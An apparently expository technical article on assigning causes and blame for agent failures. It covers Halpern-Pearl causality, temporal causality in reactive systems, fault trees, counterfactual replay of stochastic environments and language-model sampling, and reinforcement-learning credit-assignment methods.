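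Suppose that before its first idle step, the robot assigns equal probability to wasting three, four or ten steps in total. That first step's responsibility for a late delivery would be 0, 1 or 1/7 respectively, so its blame is the average, (0 + 1 + 1/7)/3, or about 0.38. This is higher than the step's actual responsibility of 1/7 because the robot might have wasted exactly four steps, in which case avoiding this one would have prevented the delay.

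There is some evidence that people think in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment in which a version of the model was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how participants divided responsibility within a group.

### Doing nothing for a long time

In another version, the robot charges but doesn't get the key. Once it reaches the locked door, it can radio a technician at any step, and the technician will open the door whenever it calls, but the robot never calls.

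A call at any one step would have opened the door, so the failure to call at each step is a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1. A log of the first 500 steps at the door therefore contains 500 full causes. This is the reverse of the wasted steps, where no step was a cause by itself, but it is just as unhelpful because nothing distinguishes step 137 from step 138. The mistake is a single fact about the whole period, that the agent did not call.

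In *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (2022), Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues proposed a way to state such facts as causes. A *reactive system* is one that keeps interacting with its surroundings, possibly forever, such as a lift controller or a computer chip. Their theory treats properties of whole runs, rather than events, as causes and effects. It describes a system in terms of its inputs and outputs, so here the robot's calls are the input, and the building, including its door and technician, is the system.

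*Linear temporal logic* is a standard notation for properties of this kind. If h means "the robot calls for help", the cause is

□¬h

The box means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means "at every step, the robot does not call for help".

Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, give three conditions for a property to be a cause of an effect on a particular run:

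- The run has both the cause property and the effect property.
- The most similar runs without the cause property don't have the effect property either.
- No narrower property meets the first two conditions.

These play the same roles as the three Halpern-Pearl conditions, but the measure of similarity is new. In the version Carelli and colleagues use for illustration, run A is at least as similar to the actual run as run B is if every input that differs from the actual run in A also differs from it in B. Among the runs in which the robot calls, those with a single call are the most similar. The door opens in all of them, so □¬h meets the second condition.

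The theory also deals with the 120 causes. It gives the late parcel a single cause, the property that the robot wasted at least four of those ten steps. In a run without this property, the robot wasted at most three of the ten. It may have wasted steps outside the ten instead, but undoing those extra changes gives a run that is closer to what actually happened and in which the parcel is on time. A narrower property would exclude runs in which the parcel is late and stays late however many of the changes we undo. Carelli and colleagues describe a cause in general as the largest set of runs that have the effect and keep it as we move back towards what actually happened. An effect therefore can't have 120 rival causes.

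At first, an investigator had to propose a cause and have a program check it, or let the program try one candidate after another. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) gave an algorithm that constructs the cause directly as an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the runs with the causal property. Carelli and colleagues prove that for some effects the automaton's size must grow doubly exponentially (as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ) with the size of the effect's description. It can also grow exponentially with the size of the system, which is the more serious limit in practice because systems are usually much larger than the descriptions of what went wrong with them. Constructing the cause this way may be feasible for a robot in a small building, but nobody can write out a neural network in the form the algorithm needs.

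Carelli and colleagues also ask whether an effect has a cause of the same kind. An effect about something that never happens or is always the case, such as "the door never opens", always does. Likewise, effects that are complete after finitely many steps, such as "the robot eventually crashes", have causes that are too. But an effect like "from some point on, the robot stays stuck" need not have a cause of its own kind. They note that the usual rule that causes come before effects has no clear equivalent here, since properties of an endless run don't happen one before another.

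In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) look instead for what was enough to produce an effect. In one of their examples, a program shares a resource between two users, but once user 1 has made a request, user 2 never gets access again. On a run where both users make requests at every step, user 1's request at step 0 is enough to explain why user 2 was shut out forever. Any one of user 1's requests is enough to explain why user 1 got access, and the property "user 1 makes a request at some point" covers them all. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that a unique most general property of this sort always exists.

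Their approach does not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, since either was enough to break the bottle. For the late parcel, any four of the ten wasted steps were enough to cause the delay, which gives 210 possible sets. Avoiding any seven would have prevented it, which gives another 120. Both lists follow from the fact that the agent wasted ten steps when the parcel could have arrived on time with at most three wasted.

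### Everyone else who did nothing

The robot at the door also raises the problem of Halpern's hundred doctors. A passer-by could have opened the door, so the passer-by's omission is also a cause under the equations.

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) describes the same difficulty with robots and objects. Suppose a robot pushes a block from position 50 to position 52 while an obstacle sits behind the block at position 20. The block would have stopped if the obstacle had been in front of it, so the obstacle's position passes the but-for test. By this test, in a room full of objects, every object's position is a cause.

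Their remedy is to divide the possible situations into regions according to which variables matter in each. When the obstacle is far away, the block's final position depends only on the robot, so only the robot counts as a cause. Their program learns these regions from data. It identified causes more accurately than existing rules of thumb in a simplified version of Breakout and a simulated pushing task.

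This works well for the obstacle, because distance makes it irrelevant over a wide range of positions. The passer-by is a harder case. If either a call or a passer-by could have got the door open, they play the same role in the equation, so no division into regions based on that equation alone can distinguish them. As with the doctors, the difference has to come from what is normal, such as a rule or an expectation that a stuck robot will call for help.

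### Fault trees

Engineers have long used *fault trees* to study failures that take several faults at once. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system and breaks it down into smaller failures, joined by AND and OR gates, until it reaches basic events such as a power cut. A *minimal cut set* is a set of basic events that is enough to make the system fail, but would not be enough if any event were removed.

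In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) work out what each version of the Halpern-Pearl definition implies for fault trees. Their example is a lock in Utrecht with an underwater camera, where the public can ring an online doorbell when they see a fish waiting. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock's operator fail to notice the fish. The minimal cut sets are therefore the power cut alone, and the public's failure together with the operator's.

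A cut set is a combination of events that would be enough for failure. Suppose all three basic events happened. Restoring the power wouldn't have opened the lock, because nobody had noticed the fish. Under the modified definition there are two causes: the power cut together with the public's failure, and the power cut together with the operator's failure. Caltais and colleagues prove that, in general, the causes under this definition are the smallest sets of actual events whose absence would have prevented the failure. Each cause therefore includes at least one event from every cut set that occurred.

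The late parcel fits this pattern. Any four of the 33 steps form a minimal cut set, so there are 40,920 such sets. The robot actually wasted ten steps, which contain 210 of these sets, and breaking all 210 takes seven changes.

Under the two earlier versions, causes in a fault tree are always single events, and every event in a cut set that occurred is a cause. Those versions also depend on how someone draws the tree. Suppose the power and the public fail but the operator does not. In the tree just described, the public's failure is not a cause under any version. But an engineer could draw the same logic differently, so that the lock fails if both "power or public" and "power or operator" fail. Under the original definition, the public's failure is then a cause, although both trees give the same outcome in every situation. Caltais and colleagues defend this, arguing that the gates in between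 can stand for real subsystems that might fail by themselves. Under the modified definition, the same basic events are causes in both trees, which helps when nobody is sure how to draw them.

It is also easier to use. In a fault tree, repairing another fault never causes a failure. To check a proposed cause, we therefore need only confirm that undoing all its members prevents the failure and that undoing all but one does not, whichever one is left out. This check takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, whereas checking a cause under the earlier versions is NP-complete. Listing every cause can still take exponential time.

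The same feature limits what these trees can represent. They have no NOT gate and no order of events. A standard fault tree for the delivery robot's original failure would have to leave out the "not B" in L = (not B) and N. It would wrongly show both the dead battery and the locked door stopping the robot, and would include the missing key in the cause. Fault trees suit failures that build up from causes in any order better than failures in which one cause acts first and keeps another from taking effect.

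### A habit that the agent brings to every run

The ten wasted steps might all have had one source. If the robot stops whenever it sees a shadow, and the route had ten shadows, we would naturally say that this habit made the parcel late.

In a real case, researchers trained agents on the usual CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the far right-hand end, and then put the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking it up only by accident. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had studied with saliency maps did the same. In one run that the researchers plotted, the agent's value estimate rose much more as it approached the right-hand wall than when it was near the coin. The failure became less common when the researchers varied the coin's position in some training levels.

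Suppose an agent of this sort runs past a coin and finishes the level without it. In the equations of the previous section, an agent's action depends on its information and on chance, A = g(I, U), and whatever the agent has learned to pursue is part of the function g. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts only the values of variables as causes, so the learned goal can't be a cause in this model. A lasting condition can be a cause if the model has a variable for it. Halpern gives thirty years of heavy smoking and a car's faulty brakes as examples.

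Let G be the agent's goal, which is either "end" or "coin", and write A = g(I, G, U). On the failed run, G = end. If we set G to "coin" and the agent then collects the coin, the goal is a but-for cause of the failure with a responsibility of 1. The coin's unusual position is also a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1, since the agent would have reached the coin in its usual place.

Individual steps explain the failure less well than the goal does. If we change one step, the agent normally goes back to running right, so getting it to collect the coin may require a jump and changes to several steps in a row. The step-level cause is then a set of steps, while the goal is a single cause that acts through all of them. Similarly, when a robot stops at shadows, the habit has a responsibility of 1 and each wasted step has a responsibility of 1/7.

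The agent has the same goal on every run, but the goal doesn't cause every failure. Suppose the agent hits a buzzsaw early in a level, at a point where a coin-seeking agent would have taken the same path. The agent would still have crashed if G were different, so the goal didn't cause the crash. It is therefore worth including the goal in a model of the particular run, rather than just noting that the agent has the wrong goal.

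A neural network has no labelled variable G that an engineer can change. The closest practical substitute is to replace the whole policy with one trained on levels where the coin's position varies, then replay the level. If the new policy collects the coin, the difference in training mattered on this level, but the goal may not be all that changed, since the new policy may also jump differently or judge distances better. Editing the network, as Hilton and colleagues did when they removed the buzzsaw feature, would be more targeted, but it requires finding the part that makes the agent head for the end of the level.

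"Goal" may not be the right word, because an agent with the goal of reaching the end and one that simply keeps moving right behave the same way in these levels. A level that ended on the left would distinguish the two. Until someone runs that test, a neutral variable such as "trained with the coin always at the end" is easier to defend.

The modeller also has to say in advance which alternatives to the agent's policy count. For almost any failure, some better policy would have avoided it, so if the variable can take any policy, the agent's policy becomes a cause of nearly everything that goes wrong. "The agent would have got the coin if it had been trained with coins in different places" is informative because it names one alternative that somebody could have chosen.

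The failed run alone can't show that G was "end", let alone how the agent would have acted with a different value of G. The agent might have missed one coin because it timed a jump badly, and on ordinary levels both goals lead to the same place. The evidence comes from moving the coin on many levels and seeing the agent repeatedly run past it.

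## How can anyone know what would have happened otherwise?

Every test for a cause described so far compares the actual run with a run that never took place. For the delivery robot, we could work out that second run from the equations. When a real failure involves chance, the data may not determine the equations, however much data there is.

### One failure, three models

Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, and each succeeds with probability 0.5. It takes A and fails. Would B have succeeded? That depends on how chance enters the equations:

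- If both actions succeed when the same coin lands heads, the coin must have landed tails, so B would also have failed.
- If A succeeds on heads and B succeeds on tails, B would have succeeded.
- If each action has its own coin, A's failure tells us nothing about B, which would have succeeded with probability 0.5.

All three models give each action a 0.5 chance of success, so they fit any record of past attempts equally well. More trials won't help distinguish them, because each trial shows the result of only one action. In all three models, B would have succeeded in half of the runs in which the agent takes A. Those are the runs in which A succeeded if the actions share a coin, and the runs in which A failed if their results are always opposite.

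An investigator can therefore know every *transition probability* (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and still not know whether taking A caused this failure, because taking A is a but-for cause in the second model but not in the first. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) makes the same point about environments with any number of outcomes, and stresses that the assumptions needed to choose a model can't be tested with data.

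The delivery robot has this problem too. Its equations assume that the coin it tosses at the key would have landed tails even if the robot had charged. If charging could have changed the toss, the robot might have taken the key and finished. Its chance of finishing after charging is 0 if the coin lands the same way, 1 if it lands the opposite way, and 0.5 if we treat the toss as a new one.

### Choosing a single model

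Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i under the actual action and p′ᵢ its probability under the alternative. If outcome i occurred and

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

then outcome j would not have occurred under the alternative. In other words, the outcome changes only to one whose probability grew by a larger factor. In the coin example both ratios are 1, so B would have failed.

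They motivate the condition with a case that has four outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. A common way to simulate a random outcome is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and pick a random point. Outcome 2 occurred, so the point must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. If we keep the same point but use the alternative's probabilities, it lands on outcome 3. If we had laid the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would land on outcome 4, even though both orders reproduce every probability.

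Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Stability rules it out but still allows outcomes 2 and 4. To get a definite probability for each, Oberst and Sontag use a *Gumbel-max model*, which picks

the outcome j with the highest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

Each gⱼ is a separate noise value, −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. This rule selects each outcome with its correct probability. To work out what would have happened, we draw noise values under which the rule selects the actual outcome, then replace each pⱼ with p′ⱼ while keeping the noise the same. In the four-outcome case, outcome 2 would have happened again with probability 0.77, and outcome 4 would have replaced it with probability 0.23.

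The model always satisfies stability and works for any finite set of outcomes, which partly explains why it became common. Triantafyllou and colleagues used it for their Goofspiel experiments, but they warn that the choice of model can significantly affect causal claims.

Assuming stability can give a definite but wrong answer. Suppose A and B are two corridors and exactly one of them is blocked, with equal chances. If the robot finds A blocked, B must be clear, yet stability implies that B would have failed too. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal that stability must be justified by knowledge of the particular field. What a model treats as chance is often a fact that nobody recorded, and here the better solution is to add a variable for which corridor is blocked and then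 check it.

Gumbel-max models can also give odd answers where stability allows more than one. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes an agent that could have reached places 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and reached place 1. From a different starting state, it would have reached place 0 with probability 0.4 or place 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model raises the probability of place 2 from 0.6 to 0.65, although the agent could have reached place 2 on the actual run and didn't. To prevent this, the paper adds a condition called *counterfactual monotonicity*, which requires that seeing an outcome happen doesn't make it less likely under the alternative, and that seeing a possible outcome not happen doesn't make it more likely. On its own, this condition excludes the model with opposite results in the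 coin example but allows the other two.

*Noise monotonicity* is a different condition, despite the name. It requires a ranking of the outcomes in which a higher noise value never produces a lower-ranked outcome, which amounts to fixing one order on the line. Triantafyllou and colleagues rely on it for their sepsis simulations. They point out that the condition restricts only the answers to counterfactual questions and is compatible with any set of transition probabilities. Therefore, no record of patients could show it to be false.

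*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) instead assumes separate noise for every combination of state and action, as part of a method for dividing credit among steps. The replay reuses the recorded events while the state and action match the original run, and samples new ones once they differ. If the two runs later reach the same state at the same step, the recorded events apply again. This gives 0.5 in the coin example. The drawback is that even a trivial change replaces the recorded events with new random ones. If the robot had driven slightly more slowly, this method would redraw every later gust of wind until the two runs met again.

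The answers also depend on how the modeller labels the outcomes. So far, "failed" has meant the same thing for both actions. Suppose the actions lead to different rooms, and the model lists "failed in room A" and "failed in room B" as separate outcomes. Neither outcome of action B was possible under action A, so there is nothing to compare when we apply stability.

| Assumption | Chance that B would have succeeded, if A and B share outcomes | The same chance, if their outcomes have separate labels |
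|---|---|---|
| None beyond the transition probabilities | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Counterfactual monotonicity | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Counterfactual stability | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Gumbel-max model | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noise monotonicity | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the ranking |
| Separate noise for each state and action | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the Gumbel-max model, merely relabelling the outcomes changes the answer from 0 to 0.5. An investigator who reports one of these numbers should also report the model used to calculate it.

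### Giving a range

The first row of the table may look like giving up, but a range can be informative. Suppose A fails half the time and B succeeds 90% of the time. Out of 100 occasions, A would fail on 50 and B would fail on only 10, so B must succeed on at least 40 of the 50 on which A fails. Whatever the causal model, there was at least an 80% chance that B would have succeeded. In general, if q is the probability of what happened and p is the probability of the alternative outcome under the other action, the range runs from

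max(0, (p + q − 1) / q) to min(1, p / q)

Lally and colleagues derive formulas like this for each step of a run, with and without assuming stability and monotonicity. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grew exponentially with the size of the environment. Using the new formulas was 4 to 251 times as fast as building a Gumbel-max model.

The ranges were narrow when the environment was fairly predictable and wide when it wasn't. In one version of a grid world, the average width was 0.08 with both assumptions and 0.10 without them. In a more random version, it was 0.55 with them and 0.65 without. Lally and colleagues conclude that the assumptions aren't very restrictive. But the averages may understate the effect of stability, which works by setting upper limits to 0, because they leave out every transition whose upper limit is 0.

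They also used the ranges to choose better actions for recorded runs. Under the least favourable model, their choices did better than those based on a Gumbel-max model in all five environments. In the more random grid world, their choices earned an average reward of −81, compared with −230 for the Gumbel-max choices. They designed their method to do well in the worst case, so this result mainly shows how badly a Gumbel-max recommendation can turn out if the real causal model is different.

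In practice, investigators also have to estimate the transition probabilities, which adds statistical uncertainty to the causal uncertainty. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) account for both in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They asked how much reward a better policy would have earned on 100 recorded runs in a grid world. The average range was 183 to 398 when they estimated the probabilities from 10,000 runs, 241 to 389 with a million runs, and 249 to 387 with the exact probabilities. More data removes the statistical uncertainty, but it cannot make the range narrower than with the exact probabilities, because the causal uncertainty remains.

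Their method then looks for the fewest actions that an agent would have had to change to reach a target reward, on average, under every model in the range. They call the result a robust analogue of an actual cause. In one run, an agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most cases, but it would never have reached the goal. When the method could change two, the agent reached the goal in over 60% of cases. Gumbel-max models often underestimated how many actions had to change, so an engineer who relied on one might stop after an insufficient repair. (The method still assumes stability and monotonicity, so it could give the wrong answer about the blocked corridors.)

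A hidden state makes this harder, because the investigator doesn't know what the actual situation was either. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, calculate ranges for such cases and apply them to breast cancer, where no one directly observes how a patient's condition changes over time.

Ranges don't protect against leaving out something important. Oberst and Sontag show how serious such an omission can be, using 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They trained a treatment policy on records that omitted blood glucose and diabetes. According to their model, about 10% of the patients died but would probably have lived under the new policy. The new policy was actually worse than the one that had treated them. For one patient, it would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, yet all five simulated alternatives ended with the patient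 going home. Oberst and Sontag recommend using such cases to decide which charts a doctor should review, which is sensible because the chart could show the missing glucose reading.

### What a simulator settles

If the failed run took place inside a simulator, the simulator's code is the causal model. An engineer can restore the state saved just before a step, change the action, and continue with the same random numbers to see what would have happened in the simulator. A saved state without the random numbers is less useful. Rerunning the coin example with new numbers would only show that B succeeds half the time, which we already knew.

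A fixed random seed can also mislead. The seed determines a sequence of random numbers, but it doesn't tie each number to a particular event. Suppose a simulator draws one number for every gust of wind and an extra one whenever the robot docks at a charger. If the robot charges at step 2, each later gust gets a different number than it would have if the robot hadn't charged, so charging appears to change the wind. Giving each kind of event its own numbers at each step prevents this.

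When a simulator stands in for a real robot, even perfect records aren't enough to show what would have happened otherwise. Fixing the seed makes the simulator's answer repeatable, but the answer may still be wrong about the real run. One programmer might write that A and B both succeed when the random number is below 0.5. Another might write that A succeeds below 0.5 and B succeeds above it. Both simulators have the right probabilities, but after a run in which A was tried, they give opposite answers about whether B would have succeeded.

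Chance in the environment makes this question hard to answer. If the environment is deterministic and the simulator is accurate, the saved state and the new actions determine what would have happened.

### Replaying a language model's choices

A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and a sampler then picks one at random using those probabilities. The sampler is software, so engineers can choose how it uses chance before anything goes wrong. Chatzi and colleagues build a sampler that uses the Gumbel-max rule, and they save the state of the random number generator at every token. To ask what the model would have written after a different word, they change the word and reuse the same random numbers for every later token.

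They note that reusing the seed isn't enough. Suppose a model answers "My favorite color is blue" and continues. If we change "blue" to "purple" and restart generation from the same seed, the random number that originally picked "My" now picks the word after "purple".

They tested the method by replacing single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, twice per answer. With two different models, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew new noise. This held even with common sampler settings that exclude unlikely tokens, under which stability is no longer guaranteed. But small changes still had large effects. When they changed a sea captain's name from Lyra to Maeve, the next part of the story stayed the same, but then Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everyone she loved. Because the noise was the same, the name must have made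 the difference on this occasion, but that doesn't show that the name Maeve generally leads to happier endings.

If nobody saved the noise, researchers can reconstruct possible values from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to draw noise values that would have led the sampler to choose each token in the text. The method requires the model's scores for all the tokens it could have written, and many sets of noise values fit the same text, so one replay gives only one possible answer. It also assumes that the text came from a Gumbel-max sampler. If it came from another kind, the reconstructed noise never existed. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other samplers would give other counterfactuals, and defend their choice partly by its long use in research on decision making.

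Their method can also show what an edited model would have written on the same occasion, which is useful when the suspected cause is something the model has learned. They edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome and replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new sentences gave Rome as its location, and unrelated details often changed too. Early differences in wording accumulated because each token depends on all the previous ones. An engineer who edits out a suspected fault and sees a different result should therefore check whether removing the fault or a side effect of the edit changed the result.

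Researchers have begun to use this kind of replay for practical tasks. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the target score in a prompt and reuses the noise to produce a higher- or lower-scoring version of a student's writing that stays close to the original.

### Replaying an agent that acts on the world

Tool results in an agent's transcript, such as the output of web searches and commands, also make replay harder. If a changed step produces a longer search result, the saved noise no longer lines up with the same points in the agent's later work. Engineers could reduce this problem by starting a new noise sequence at each step, but a changed plan may have no steps that match the original ones.

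Saved tool results are valid only while the agent makes the same calls in the same circumstances. Suppose an agent deleted a file at step 12 and failed at step 40 because the file was missing. If an engineer changes step 12 so that the agent keeps the file, the saved "file not found" message from step 40 is wrong. The engineer has to restore the files as they were before step 12 and run the later commands again. This works well for programming tasks in a closed environment, where a snapshot can include everything the agent can change.

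A snapshot can't include the rest of the world, so if the changed run makes a search that the agent never made, today's results may include pages that didn't exist on the day of the failure. Prices may also have changed, and other people may have edited shared documents. With a log of the time and full response of every call, the investigator can at least tell which parts of a replay come from the record.

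Some actions can't be repeated safely. If an agent sent a customer the wrong invoice, nobody should send a second one to find out how the customer would have reacted. The replay has to stop there or use an invented reply, perhaps from another language model. As in the coin example, we can't tell whether this customer would have paid a correct invoice, even from an accurate estimate that 70% of customers would have. If the replay shows that the agent would have written the correct amount, an investigator can say so with confidence, but should report whether the customer would have paid as a probability or a range.

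## Can the methods that train agents say which step caused a failure?

Replaying a run with one step changed is slow, and sometimes impossible. Training methods already score each step, usually without any replay, so reusing those scores as explanations is appealing.

The *credit assignment problem*, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is the problem of dividing credit for an outcome among the steps that led to it. It is hard because rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, with little information about which actions mattered. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) finds that researchers share an informal notion of credit but have not agreed on a mathematical definition. Most methods estimate some form of an action's influence on later reward.

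### Right on average, wrong on one run

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy after each run in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Gₜ − V(sₜ))

Here aₜ is the action taken in state sₜ, Gₜ is the reward collected from step t onwards, and ∇ log π is the change to the policy that makes the action more likely. Training makes the action more likely if Gₜ is higher than the value function V predicted, and less likely if it is lower. Each action gets credit or blame for everything that came after it, including things it couldn't have affected.

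This works because the errors cancel out over many runs. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues give an example where the reward is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent takes the right action. A wrong action with heads earns 100, and a right action with tails earns 1. Over thousands of runs, heads comes up about equally often with both actions, so the right action's average reward is about one point higher. But someone explaining a single bad run can't remove the coin's effect by averaging.

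Li and colleagues also prove that replacing these returns with their own credits, which come from replaying runs with steps changed, would leave the average update to the policy the same. Two methods can therefore disagree about the steps of a particular run and still train the agent in the same direction on average. So an agent's success in learning is weak evidence that the step scores used to train it are accurate for any one run.

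### Watching the value fall

*Temporal-difference learning* scores a step by how much it changed the agent's prospects:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If there is no reward until the end and no discount, δₜ is the change in the value estimate. People often inspect a run by plotting this estimate over time and looking for where it drops.

V can drop because of bad luck as well as a bad choice. The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), removes the effect of luck that follows the action by averaging over it. Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in state s. If an unexpected gust drains the robot's battery, V falls, but the advantage of the robot's previous action doesn't change.

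Even a perfectly accurate plot can point to the wrong step. Suppose the delivery robot tosses its coins as before, skips both the charger and the key, and has a low-battery light that comes on at step 7. What the plot looks like depends on what information the value network receives:

| Information the value network receives | At the start | After the charger (step 2) | After the key (step 4) | After the light comes on (step 7) |
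|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery gauge and key hook | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key hook and low-battery light | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-battery light only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Each entry is the correct chance of finishing, given that information. The first plot drops at the charger. The second drops at the key because a robot without a key can't finish, whatever the state of its battery, but the key played no part in the failure. The third drops at step 7, five steps after the robot drove past the charger. The drop marks when the estimate first included the information that lowered it, which may be long after the event that caused the failure.

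The first plot also gives the right answer only because the charger comes first. If the stops were reversed, the value would fall to 0 at the key and couldn't fall again at the charger, even though the battery would still be what stopped the robot.

Real value networks also make mistakes, like the brief spikes in CoinRun that had no effect on what the agent did. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds that value functions tend to give similar values to neighbouring states, so it is hard to tell which step matters.

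Early in training, the plot may stay flat near the cause. When the only reward comes at the end, the simplest form of temporal-difference learning moves credit back by one step per run, so it takes about 100 runs to reach the first of 100 steps. Li and colleagues tested this kind of delay with a "combination lock", where the agent has to make the right choice many times in a row and can always take a smaller immediate reward instead. All the older methods had failed by the time the lock needed 15 correct choices, even though each started with a recording of one successful run.

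### Predicting the return and looking back from the end

From 2019 onwards, researchers looked for ways to assign credit that depended less on how close an action was to the reward. *RUDDER* (2019) trains a network g to predict a run's total return from the steps so far. The credit for step t is the change in that prediction:

g(steps up to t) − g(steps up to t − 1)

Because g's prediction is based on the whole record up to that point, it can reflect a skipped charger even when the robot has no battery gauge. On the failed run, an accurate prediction falls from 1/4 to 0 when the robot skips the charger, so that step scores −1/4 and skipping the key scores 0. If the key comes first, the scores swap, as they do with the advantage.

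*Hindsight credit assignment* (HCA), also from 2019, works backwards from the outcome. It compares how likely an action was, given what happened later, with how likely the policy was to choose it:

P(aₜ | sₜ, outcome) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

A ratio of 1 means that the outcome carries no information about the action. *COCOA* (2023) instead asks how much the action raised the probability of the outcome:

P(outcome | sₜ, aₜ) / P(outcome | sₜ) − 1

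By Bayes' rule, this equals the HCA ratio minus 1 if both methods use the same outcome. In practice they learn different quantities, and COCOA typically uses a reward as the outcome, while the original HCA can use a later state.

For the robot, the ratios depend on which outcome is chosen. If the outcome is "no reward", two thirds of failed runs skipped the charger, compared with half of all runs, so the ratio is 4/3. Failure is already certain when the robot reaches the key, so the ratio for skipping the key is 1. Changing the order of the stops swaps these results too. But if the outcome is "battery dead at step 8", every such run skipped the charger and only half skipped the key, so the ratio is 2 for the charger and 1 for the key, whichever stop comes first.

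This is the best result of any of these methods on the robot, and it comes from describing how the robot failed instead of just recording that it did. But the ratio is still a statistic about many runs. Suppose that in one rare run a technician replaces the battery at step 7, whatever its charge, and the new battery is faulty and dies at step 8. If the final state looks the same, skipping the charger still gets a ratio close to 2, although it had nothing to do with this failure.

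*Counterfactual credit assignment* (CCA), from 2021, tries to subtract the luck from a run:

Gₜ − E[Gₜ | sₜ, Φₜ]

Φₜ is a learned summary of the rest of the run, which should help predict the return without revealing which action the agent took at step t. When CCA scores the charger, Φₜ can include the result of the coin toss at the key. The robot lost that toss, so it was going to fail whether it charged or not. The expected return is therefore 0, and the charger gets no blame. With perfect hindsight, CCA assigns no blame to the omission at the key either, which matches the but-for test on both omissions.

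| Method, with exact estimates | Skipping the charger | Skipping the key | Step it blames if the key comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage or RUDDER | −1/4 | 0 | key |
| HCA, given no reward | 4/3 | 1 | key |
| HCA, given a dead battery | 2 | 1 | charger |
| COCOA, given no reward | 1/3 | 0 | key |
| COCOA, given a dead battery | 1 | 0 | charger |
| CCA | 0 | 0 | neither |

(The table assumes that the state includes the battery level and whether the robot has the key.)

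Later methods mostly refine these ideas. *Quantile credit assignment* (2023) estimates the run's luck as a percentile, then compares the chosen action with the alternatives at the same percentile. This assumes that a run in the luckiest tenth under one action would also have been in the luckiest tenth under another. That assumption is much like noise monotonicity and just as untestable. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2024) divides a run's return into its expected value at the start, the advantages of the agent's actions, and a separate term for luck at each step. Li and colleagues point out that earlier methods used the word "counterfactual" for looking back from a known outcome, not for replaying the run.

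### Skill and luck

Li and colleagues built a small test, SkillLuck, to find out whether a method can distinguish a good choice from good luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the reward is 1 or 0 depending on the last action. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the last action is.

Suppose an agent that acts at random takes the luck branch and wins. Its last action deserves no credit. Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only the advantage and their own method gave that action no credit.

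Some of the errors follow from the formulas. Methods that discount the final reward by its distance from each action give the last action the most credit. RUDDER's credits must add up to the whole return, with no separate term for luck. Its prediction is 0.5 until the reward arrives, so when the agent wins 1, the extra half point has to go to some step, most naturally the last. CCA makes a similar error if its summary of the future leaves out the result of the chance draw.

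Errors by HCA and COCOA are harder to explain. With exact probabilities, the last action on the luck branch has an HCA ratio of 1 and a COCOA score of 0, both meaning it had no influence. If these methods credit the action, the cause must be inaccurate learned estimates or treating the neutral ratio of 1 as positive credit. Better estimates or a more careful reading of the ratio would remove this error, but RUDDER would make its error even with perfect predictions.

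The advantage fails a second part of the test. Li and colleagues argue that the first action deserves more credit when the agent wins on the skill branch than when it wins on the luck branch. But an agent that acts at random wins half the time on either branch, so the advantage of the first action is 0 in both cases. This requirement is more debatable, because choosing the skill branch allowed a good last action to matter but didn't improve a random agent's chances.

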